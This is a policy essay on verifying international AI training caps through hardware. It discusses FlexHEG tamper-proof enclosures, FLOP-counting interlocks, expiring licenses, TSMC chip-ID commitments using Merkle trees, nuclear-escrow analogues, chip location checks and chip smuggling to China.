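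The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Its walls contain sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors running while the device is unplugged. If the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys. The tamper-proof version also destroys the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses across it. IBM and Private Machines already sell security modules with the top rating for physical protection under the US FIPS 140 standard. AI chips are harder to enclose because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the wall.

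Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so the guarantee processors have to work together. They encrypt the data that passes between enclosures and exchange keys only with approved devices, which prevents the owner from adding an outside chip or altering messages. In one version, each processor needs an outside authority's permission to connect, which shows the authority how the owner has arranged the cluster. In the other, which an unlisted site would need, each processor looks up the keys in a table stored on the device. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of an H100's for the network connection, 3 percent for the links between neighboring chips, or 11 percent for memory traffic.

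Rival states would also have to trust the device itself. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the part of the series on treaties, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. A backdoor in one bloc's parts would then be of little use, because the other bloc's parts would still work. In Aarne and Petrie's example, doubling the protection raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent, and they think the proposal could still be viable at that cost.

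### Counting toward a cap

Enforcing a cap of 10^25 FLOP on any training run requires a count that follows the model from chip to chip. A counter that only stopped each chip at the cap would never be triggered, because one H100 working at full speed would need about 317 years to reach it.

In Petrie and Aarne's method, the owner first switches each chip off and on, which wipes its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and starts counting its operations from zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data and how many operations each had done. The receiving chip's interlock adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed. The sum of the counts is the amount of computation behind the data.

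| Step | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs now correctly add up to 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A log with separate entries for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, while the chips routinely send each other gigabytes.

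*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) explains that the processors enforce the cap by blocking any operation that would combine results from several chips and push the total over the limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at full speed would stop after a little under twelve days, wherever it was, without sending a message to anyone.

The owner could try to evade this by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model again as if it were training data. Petrie and Aarne offer two defenses. The interlock could admit only data that an auditor has examined, for example by sampling it to confirm that people wrote it. Or the owner could be required to publish a hash of any new data, which the interlock would admit only after a set period. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take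 ten stages and more than two years of waiting.

A user's question can't take three months to reach a chatbot, so the interlock would also have to let in small amounts of unexplained data and log them so that they didn't add up to a large amount. This seems workable, since questions are tiny compared with a model's weights. But the count can miss work that never led to a message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

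### Who can change the rules

The rules will have to change as engineers find bugs and the parties revise the cap. A guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if enough of the authorized parties have signed it. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, these parties are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must sign any new rule. This prevents one group from writing rules against another, but it also lets the party most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are.

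Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, so owners cannot keep using old rules. But a state could then halt every protected chip by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version, although with three parties, two could still threaten to withhold the extension. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to a stricter cap in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers. One remedy is to keep each party's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so nobody can sign two conflicting versions. Chips could also fall back on a permanent baseline when an update expires, such as a limit on cluster size that lets small jobs continue.

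Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) sets two hardware requirements that matter for unlisted sites. The hardware must never let an authority covertly watch what the owner is doing, whatever updates come later. Its core functions must also work when data can flow into the site but not out, a restriction that a data diode enforces physically by passing signals in only one direction. The site could receive new rules by broadcast, as often as every ten minutes in an emergency. Even a location check could work this way, so the hardware would never have to send a signal that might reveal the site's address. The authority could decide which computations may run, but only under policies it had disclosed, with no secret off switch.

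In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), including Dalrymple, doubt that early versions can keep the promise about later updates. To keep it, the device would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can change, with an exact definition of what counts as a backdoor or as reporting to an authority. Any mistake in that layer would be permanent. The promise matters most to small states and private owners, because a state with a veto could refuse to sign an update that spied on it.

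### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing is similar to FlexHEG but simpler. The chip runs for a fixed period and then stops unless its owner loads a new license signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The license can arrive by any route, including a hand-carried drive, so the site needs no internet connection. Without a new license, the chip stops even if only its owner knows where it is.

The device needs a reliable clock, or it can count the chip's working cycles. If it counts cycles, an owner could leave chips idle to save up running time for later, though the issuer could discourage this by asking for usage reports. Shorter licenses limit how long a cheater can continue after being caught, but they make more work for operators.

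A license alone does not measure training. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on evidence that recent work followed the rules, and random inspections like those Shavit proposes could supply that evidence. If an owner failed to produce a chip that inspectors had asked for, the issuer could let the licenses for the owner's other chips expire. The issuer would need a directory of who owns which chips, but not the address of any data center.

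*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing two other mechanisms alongside FlexHEG to reduce risks sooner: offline licensing and "fixed set," which limits how many chips can work together. Chipmakers might be able to add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, but firmware alone does not fully protect against tampering by an owner with physical access.

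The larger obstacle is political, because whoever issues licenses can switch off a rival's computers. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in a license system it had built to restrict the other bloc's chips. The United States and China are unlikely to accept licenses from each other. They could require signatures from both countries, but then each could shut down the other's computers by refusing to sign.

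### Prototypes and funding

The 2024 memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In their interim report that year, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, for less than $5,000 a unit including the AI processor. They meant it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in April 2025 measures a chip's power use from outside but does not control what the chip may load. Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEGs as conceptual.

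Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan prioritizes a tamper-evident enclosure over a tamper-proof one, because they expect companies to develop stronger protection anyway to secure model weights. Even if the plan succeeded, somebody would still have to inspect the chips.

They also wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That now looks very ambitious. Building it into AI chips would take chipmakers one to four years, and Epoch AI estimates that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If a chipmaker started at the end of 2026, its new chips would therefore displace older ones between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing servers would be faster, perhaps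 taking two to four years if the integration went smoothly, but would give an attacker more opportunities to separate the protection from the chip.

### Three conditions for dropping the registry

By 2025 the designers had given up the memo's claim, at least for early devices. Petrie and colleagues reason that nobody could justifiably trust the protections before they had seen wide use. Inspectors would have to examine some of the devices, and for that they would need a list of owners and locations. Aarne and Petrie write that a FlexHEG system could work without a registry only if:

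- every device is perfectly tamper-proof and disables itself beyond repair when someone interferes with it;
- the devices always block violations, so that nobody has to deter cheaters with the threat of punishment;
- nobody is worried about violations on chips without the protection.

They think all this is very unlikely to be true when states first rely on FlexHEGs. They therefore propose registering five things and inspecting them at random, on site:

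| Registered item | What inspectors check |
|---|---|
| AI chips with FlexHEG | The registered owner still has the chip, and it shows no signs of tampering |
| AI chips without FlexHEG | The registered owner still has the chip, and it is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster |
| Data centers | The site has no unregistered AI clusters |
| Fabs | The production lines are not making unregistered AI chips |
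| Chipmaking equipment | The machine is at its registered fab, on its registered production line |

Using chips that enforce the rules themselves now involves a longer list than the standard registry scheme does, although the design was meant to make registries unnecessary. How many entries on that list must include addresses depends on which of the conditions fails.

### Tampering by a state

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it was unclear whether a state could break the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, but found the cost per device hard to estimate.

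Experience with trusted execution environments (TEEs) gives more reason for caution. A TEE is a sealed-off area in a processor that protects programs and data even from the company operating the machine, and signs attestations of what it runs. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers TEEs promising because large companies already use them, while other hardware proposals are further from production. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs, both through physical access and with software that infers the protected data from indirect clues. Manufacturers designed TEEs mainly to withstand software attacks, whereas a treaty party would have the chips in its own buildings and could attack them physically.

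Gloria Z also points out that anyone who controls a manufacturer's master keys could, in principle, sign false attestations for chips they don't have. A government might be able to force a manufacturer in its territory to help. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot check how manufacturers design and build the hardware. FlexHEG's open design would help, but the factories would still be hard to monitor.

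A training cap may not require perfect protection, however. A thief who wants a model's weights might have to break into only one device, but a cheater who wants to exceed 10^25 FLOP in a year would need to tamper with 317 H100s and keep them running. Suppose the owner has 100,000 chips and tampering always leaves traces that inspectors recognize. A random sample of about 725 chips would then have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the 317. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the cheater would need only 32 chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 7,200 for the same chance of finding one.

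Inspectors could examine those chips at a neutral site, as Shavit proposes. They would need a directory of who owns each chip, but not the chips' addresses. Aarne and Petrie also distinguish ownership from location, writing that inspectors generally need to know who owns each chip and "ideally" where it is. Weak enclosures therefore don't by themselves make a data center registry necessary.

The enclosures would also have to survive ordinary use. Petrie and Aarne report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly or for maintenance 466 times in 54 days, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians could not open a tamper-proof enclosure to make repairs, and a false alarm could destroy a working chip.

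### Blocking every violation

A device can enforce only rules that it can check from the computation itself. A search for security flaws in software looks the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them. A cap on FLOP is much easier to check, but the interlock has to monitor all of the chip's computation.

Gloria Z points out that an attestation from today's TEEs covers one protected program, while the same chip could be running another that nobody has reported. In a data center with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, hiding 1 percent of the capacity would yield 10^24 FLOP in under four months. An interlock on the only path into the chip would close this gap, unless its firmware had a flaw. Such a flaw could be worse than a weak enclosure, because an owner might exploit it on every chip without opening any of them.

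AI could make the firmware much more trustworthy. Dalrymple argues that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs, and cites a US defense research project that ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence. The method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. These proofs take a lot of skilled labor, but Dalrymple said in February 2025 that AI might already be able to do some of it, and expects automation to make the proofs much cheaper and easier to scale.

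The guarantee processor's firmware would be a good candidate for formal proofs because it would be public and fairly small. AI could help prove that the processor never installs an update without the required signatures, or that the FLOP count never falls during a session. Each government could run the proof checker itself, so it would not matter whose AI had written the proof. Proofs would be especially valuable for the layer of firmware that nobody can change later. People would still have to define what counts as a backdoor, and the proofs would assume that the hardware runs the code correctly. The proofs also would not stop anyone from opening the enclosure, and Dalrymple considers physical protection the less certain part of the design.

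If the devices cannot block every violation, the parties also need to deter cheating. Petrie and colleagues summarize a simple model in which an agreement is stable if three conditions hold: the other parties detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at 75 percent or less, the parties see at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in developing AI without coordination, and they value winning less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

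A rough calculation gives nearly the same limits. If complying is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Deterrence also requires the others to know whose chips broke the rules. They could look this up in a directory of chip owners that doesn't list the chips' locations.

### Chips without the protection

A FlexHEG has no effect on chips that lack one, so the chips already in circulation leave a large gap, as they do with Shavit's logging. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy only about one in 64,000 of them for a year. Owners could return some of these chips for retrofitting, but a state that planned to cheat would keep back enough for such a run.

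Part of the problem would go away as older chips become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development about three to four years after its successor arrives. This helps if the treaty is meant to control only the most advanced models, but not if it sets a fixed cap, because 317 old H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in a year for as long as they keep working. Petrie and Aarne think that controlling the frontier will probably be enough, since those with the most computing power will stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones, but this would not reassure a state that regards a 10^25 FLOP model as dangerous in itself.

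This condition makes a list of sites necessary again. An ownership directory can show that a chip is missing, but not which building it is in. FlexHEG does not help inspectors find it, and they cannot recognize an undeclared data center unless they know which ones the state has declared.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own fabs could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the protection. Aarne and Petrie therefore want inspectors in the fabs and oversight of how the guarantee processors are made. The 2024 memo mentioned fab inspection only in a footnote, but without inspection the number of unprotected chips could keep growing.

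## A sealed list of chips and sites

Chips without built-in controls need some kind of list, but a state can write one without handing it over. The state publishes only a hash commitment to the list and later reveals individual entries when a check requires them, so a rival doesn't get a map of the state's data centers.

The manufacturer probably already has a list of the chips. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes that the Taiwanese company TSMC, which fabricates almost all of the world's most advanced processors, publish a fingerprint of its record of every AI chip it has made. TSMC would not have to disclose how many chips are on the record, their identifying numbers or who bought them.

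### The identifier in each die

A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's computing. Fabs make dies side by side on a wafer and test them before cutting them apart. During the test, a machine writes an identifier called an electronic chip ID, or ECID, into each die by blowing microscopic fuses. The ECID records the place of manufacture, the wafer and the die's position on it, according to IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for US engineers. Each die's ECID should therefore be unique.

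Cankaya infers from how the industry works that TSMC keeps these identifiers, but cites no statement by TSMC that it does. The inference is reasonable. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability* reports that digital dies typically contain an ECID, and that manufacturers use these identifiers to trace each unit's path through production and to increase the share of dies that work. They could hardly do this without storing the identifiers. It is less clear how many years of records TSMC keeps.

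An inspector can read the ECID without opening the package around the chip, by connecting a standard adapter to the test port, a set of four or five pins on the circuit board. This is a better check than reading a label, which can be moved to another machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an alleged smuggling scheme in which the accused put serial-number stickers on dummy servers for inspectors to find.

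Changing an ECID is much harder than moving a sticker. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so a cheater with electrical access could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses but could not change it to any number they liked. To choose the number, the cheater would have to remove the chip's package, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip. A laboratory could look for damage and for traces of the acid used to remove the package, although Cankaya found no published demonstration of the acid test for this purpose.

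Because the ECID is only a number, a cheater might build a fake board that returns one copied from a real chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then requiring a powered-on chip to sign an attestation, which a fake board cannot do without the real chip's key. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, suggests putting a tamper-resistant element in each chip to make its identifier hard to forge. TSMC's list would be more useful to inspectors if each entry also included the public key for checking the chip's signatures, though the chip's designer, rather than TSMC, may have those keys.

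### Committing before a dispute

Cankaya worries that somebody will alter the record. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometer process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC screens. TSMC said its routine monitoring had detected the activity, according to The Decoder's *US considers tracking AI chips*. The case shows only that insiders can reach sensitive systems, since photographing a screen is different from editing a database. But a state that wanted a secret data center would have a strong motive to have the record altered. If an insider deleted 50,000 entries, those chips would be missing from every later count.

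A published fingerprint would expose the deletion, because the altered record would no longer match it. The fingerprint is more convincing the earlier TSMC publishes it. If TSMC first published one after the United States and China signed a treaty in 2029, each government could suspect that the other had already pressured the company, and neither could disprove it. A fingerprint from 2026 would date from before anyone knew which entries would matter.

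The first fingerprint could not reveal changes an insider made before TSMC published it, which is a reason to start soon. TSMC would then publish a new fingerprint with each batch of chips it added to the list, without disclosing the batch's size.

Cankaya says the commitment would cost practically nothing. But it would not oblige TSMC to open the record later. The company could refuse, or the Taiwanese government could forbid disclosure, so a treaty would need the agreement of both. Cankaya suggests that TSMC could disclose individual IDs to inspectors with security clearance if needed.

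### A Merkle tree for eight chips

A Merkle tree lets TSMC prove that one chip is on its record without showing the whole record, as it would have to if it hashed the record as a single document. With eight chips, TSMC joins each chip's ID to a random number and hashes the result, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. TSMC publishes only this last hash, called the root.

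```
                     root
            ┌─────────┴─────────┐
          h1234               h5678
        ┌───┴───┐           ┌───┴───┐
       h12     h34         h56     h78
      ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐       ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
      h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose an inspector finds chip 3 in a server and wants to know whether it is on the record. TSMC supplies the chip's random number and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The inspector does the rest:

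| The inspector combines | And gets |
|---|---|
| The ID read from chip 3 and its random number | h3 |
| h3 and h4 | h34 |
| h12 and h34 | h1234 |
| h1234 and h5678 | The root |

If the result matches the published root, chip 3 was in the record when TSMC committed to it. TSMC cannot make up hashes that give the right root for a chip it left out, because it would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which takes about 2^128 attempts for a 256-bit hash function.

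The inspector learns nothing about the other seven chips. The inspector does receive h4, but the random number included in that hash keeps chip 4's ID hidden. Chip 4 may well come from the same wafer as chip 3, and a wafer has room for only a few dozen of the largest dies. Without the random number, the inspector could hash the ID for each position on the wafer until one matched h4.

Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the proof. A list of 20 million chips needs 25 levels, since 24 have room for only about 16.8 million (2^24). A proof consists of 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes. Web browsers already rely on much larger Merkle trees. Cankaya notes that Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that identify websites, has recorded over 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

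### The warhead escrow

Arms-control researchers first developed sealed lists for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed one because most states were reluctant to declare their warheads, even as a baseline for a treaty. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) designed a version that also covers sites and applied it to North Korea. The United States had asked North Korea for a detailed declaration of its nuclear sites and weapons, which American planners could have used as a target list if the talks had collapsed.

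Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of points over the map, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude (roughly a mile) apart. This gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, each with its own fixed place at the bottom of a Merkle tree. The point's coordinates, written as an 18-digit binary number, give the path to it from the root, with each digit standing for a left or right turn. Only 100 to 200 points would have a site to declare. For each of the others, North Korea would commit to an entry stating that nothing is there.

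The empty entries hide how many sites there are and let North Korea prove that a given point is not on its list. TSMC could not use the simple tree of chips to prove that a chip is not listed, because a missing chip has no fixed place in the tree.

North Korea could open each entry in layers. The outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. Each entry also includes two random numbers. North Korea chooses one, which prevents anyone from guessing the contents, and the inspectors supply the other, which proves that North Korea did not prepare the entry before receiving that number.

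At first the United States would get only the root, which is short enough for a diplomat to carry on a piece of paper. Before each inspection, North Korea would open the entry for one site. Inspectors would check that the entry was accurate and could tag the weapons they counted. North Korea would agree not to move anything between sites in the meantime, and satellites could watch for movement.

Philippe and colleagues expect confidence in the unopened entries to grow with each successful inspection. It would grow faster if the sites were chosen at random, but North Korea might prefer to set the order and start with places the United States already knew about. Those inspections would be weak evidence about the unopened entries, since a state could list its known sites honestly and lie about the rest.

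The United States could also name a place where it suspected banned work, and North Korea would open the entry for those coordinates. If the site was on the list, both sides would schedule a later inspection. If not, inspectors would have to visit to confirm that nothing banned was happening there. The risk of such a visit would give North Korea a reason to make the list complete from the start.

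The seal has to last for years, but hash functions sometimes fail. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues would let each side propose a function it trusts and combine the two, so that the seal is secure if either function is.

Later proposals build on the same idea. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, considers a state that limits its silo-based missiles without a treaty partner. The state commits to a protected declaration of its silos, public random numbers select some of them, and satellites check that these are empty. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that a state can show it is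 within a treaty's limits while keeping data about individual warheads confidential.

States have also accepted open lists. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker concludes that concerns about disclosing data centers could be manageable too. However, a data center is much easier to destroy than a hardened missile silo, so a state may be less willing to reveal one.

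### A sealed list of data centers

The following protocol adapts the escrow to AI, with rules invented for illustration. It covers an area the size of the contiguous United States, about 25 degrees of latitude by 58 of longitude. A one-arcminute grid over that area has 25 × 58 × 60² squares, or about 5.2 million, and a proof for one square takes 23 hashes.

1. For every square, the Prover writes either "no site" or the address, the number of AI chips and a hash of the list of their IDs. It adds a 256-bit random number to each entry, hashes the result and combines all the hashes into a Merkle tree.
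2. The Prover signs the root and publishes it. It repeats this every three months, and each new root comes with a hash of the previous one, so that the Prover cannot later present a different history.
3. A public source of random numbers selects a few of the Prover's chips from the production record. For each chip, the Prover opens the entry for the site that houses it. Inspectors go there at short notice, find the chip and count the others.
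4. The Verifier may name up to 20 squares a year, and the Prover opens the entry for each. If an entry contains "no site" but the Verifier still has good grounds for suspicion, inspectors visit the place.

The random number in step 1 prevents guessing. Without it, all the empty squares would have the same hash, and a rival would recognize them immediately. A rival could also try every street address in the country within minutes, because an ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second.

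Step 3 draws chips instead of squares because almost all the squares are empty. If the Prover has 300 sites, each in a different square, only about one square in 17,000 contains a site. Drawing chips also sends inspectors mostly to the biggest sites, which a rival can probably find anyway.

The Prover could try to cheat by keeping some chips at a secret site and rushing them back before an inspection. Since the entry fixes the chips' IDs, the Prover would have to bring back exactly the right ones in time. Baker suggests requiring a data center to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them out, so that it could not always claim to have just sent away the chips that inspectors ask to see.

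A bigger drawback is that an address stays known once it has been opened. This is acceptable in the nuclear escrow because North Korea would eventually reveal the whole declaration. A state that wanted to keep its small sites secret permanently could instead deliver the selected chip to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests.

Naming squares also reveals information to both sides. The Verifier would pick squares based on its suspicions, so it could use the answers to confirm suspected buildings as targets, and the Prover would learn from each request what the Verifier's spies had noticed. Picking blindly would reveal much less, since 20 random squares would have only about a one in 870 chance of hitting any of the 300 sites.

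Secure computation on the two sides' lists might reduce both leaks. *Secure and Scalable Circuit-based Protocol for Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2023) describes how parties can find the entries their lists share, or only the number of shared entries, without revealing anything else. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a privacy-preserving system for states that want to reduce their stockpiles of software exploits. An article in Lawfare argues that private computation in general could help the United States and China verify an AI treaty.

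For data centers, the Verifier could learn how many of its suspected squares were on the Prover's list without naming any of them. The method would have to use the list the Prover had already committed to. Otherwise, the Prover could submit every square in the country and match every suspected square. The Verifier would still have to name a place before inspectors could go there.

### What a commitment cannot show

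A commitment proves that the Prover has not changed its list since a certain date, but not that the list was accurate or complete on that date. If the Prover has 300 data centers and commits to only 299 of them, every proof it gives will still pass verification.

Challenges can expose the missing site only if the Verifier already suspects it. According to Baker, the IAEA's original system for checking nuclear programs concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In four states, the agency has investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. A hall with a few hundred chips might never attract an intelligence agency's attention.

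The Verifier therefore needs a total that does not come from the Prover. For AI chips, production records can provide one. The numbers below are hypothetical:

| Chips in one state | Number |
|---|---|
| Sold to owners there, according to production and sales records | 5,000,000 |
| In the sealed entries for data centers | 4,900,000 |
| In storage or transit | 60,000 |
| Scrapped | 10,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 30,000 |

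Whether this gap matters depends on the cap. If the missing chips are H100s running at full speed, they can perform 10^25 FLOP in about four days but need more than a year to reach 10^27. The Verifier could check the total without learning how many chips each site has by asking for a zero-knowledge proof, similar to the one Perry and Zhukov propose for warheads.

At present the gap would be far larger. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in under twelve days.

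Unlike a bare total, TSMC's record would show which chips are missing. Cankaya also wants to know who last had each missing chip. That requires a record of sales and deliveries, and Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs a chip's ID when it passes the chip on.

With a complete record of chips, the Prover can no longer hide a data center just by leaving it off the list, because the chips inside would be unaccounted for. It would also have to lie about the chips. If it lists them at another site, random inspections may find that they are not there. If it reports them as scrapped, the Verifier needs evidence that they were destroyed. Baker suggests having inspectors confirm the destruction, or making owners store old chips until they are obsolete.

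The Prover's remaining option is to use chips that never entered the record. Cankaya considers this far-fetched for past production, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is reasonable for chips already in use but weaker for future batches, because a treaty would give governments a reason to want unrecorded chips. The record would also leave out chips from other manufacturers' fabs, including those in China.

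The identifiers also don't prevent overproduction. *Hardware Metering* (2018), a set of university lecture slides, warns that a fab can put the same ID on several chips. An owner could then show one to inspectors and run another at a secret site, and every total would still add up.

Even an accurate record of ECIDs would not show how many chips were finished, because ECIDs identify dies. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large dies in one package, and some dies never make it through packaging. The Verifier would have to follow the dies through that stage to know how many chips came out. It would also need its own count of the wafers and dies at the fab, because the manufacturer could leave chips out of its record.

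## Proving a chip's region without its address

A location check can disclose less than opening an entry on a sealed list, which reveals a site's address to the inspector. The chip provides evidence that it is somewhere in a permitted country or region, and the Verifier does not learn which building it is in. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage of having chips attest to their own location, along with not needing an inspector to enter a data center. Nvidia already runs a version of these checks to help stop smugglers from taking its chips to China, so they are closer to practical use than most methods a treaty might rely on.

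### Timing a signed reply

The usual design measures delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is random, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the distance between the chip and the server is at most:

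5 ms × 300 km per ms = 1,500 km

Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would put the limit at 1,000 km. A Verifier that suspects a state of cheating should use the larger limit, based on the vacuum speed, because radio signals cross open air at almost that speed. A cheater with a chain of radio links could reply from 1,400 km away as quickly as an honest owner whose fiber runs 1,000 km.

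Errors can only make a chip look farther away than it is, because cable detours, queues in network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay. A cheater can add delay too, but cannot shorten the time light needs to make the trip. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network, so it proves very little.

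Geography determines how much a fast reply rules out. Mainland China and Hainan are more than 1,800 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in either. Taiwan is harder because only about 130 km of sea separate it from the mainland at the narrowest point. To rule out the mainland, a server on Taiwan's coast there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds, and every extra millisecond allowed would add 150 km to the chip's possible distance. Using several servers helps because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one.

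### Listening to satellites

A delay check requires the site to send replies, but a site that does classified work may have no outgoing connection. Dalrymple's idea of hardware that receives data and sends none suggests an alternative, in which the chip or a processor beside it receives signals from navigation satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver that picks up at least four can calculate where it is from the differences in arrival times, without transmitting anything.

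Anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate an ordinary civilian satellite signal. The check therefore needs authenticated signals, which carry a cryptographic code from the satellite operator that the receiver can verify. Europe's Galileo system adds such a code to its open signals. The receiver can use the code to confirm who wrote the message, but not where the signal was picked up. A cheater could capture genuine signals with an antenna in the permitted region and relay them to a chip elsewhere, and the chip would calculate the antenna's position instead of its own.

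Relaying the signals over 1,500 km takes at least 5 milliseconds, so a chip with a very accurate clock could detect the delay. A clock that drifts by one part in a million is off by 5 milliseconds in less than an hour and a half, and the chip could not safely correct it using the same satellites. Satellite signals are also usually too weak to reach servers indoors, so the data center's owner has to run a cable from an antenna on the roof, which gives a cheater a convenient place to interfere.

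A chip that only receives signals still has to act on its location reading. It could stop working outside the region, or sign a statement of its location that the owner later takes off-site on a drive.

Both methods fail if the signing key leaves the chip. In a delay check, the owner could copy the key to a cheap computer near the server and have that computer answer the challenges while the chip worked in another country. With the satellite method, the owner could sign a statement giving any position. A tamper-protected enclosure makes the key harder to extract, and giving every chip its own key means a cheater has to repeat the work for each one.

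### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Congress wants to know when chips sold to other countries reach China. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

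On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He had not previously acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His defense is that Nvidia did not know about the diversion, and one Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

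The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised a problem that location checks cannot solve. In his opening statement, he cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check, and a state could likewise rent chips abroad to evade a training cap. A region check alone would not reveal who was using the chips or for what.

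### The Chip Security Act

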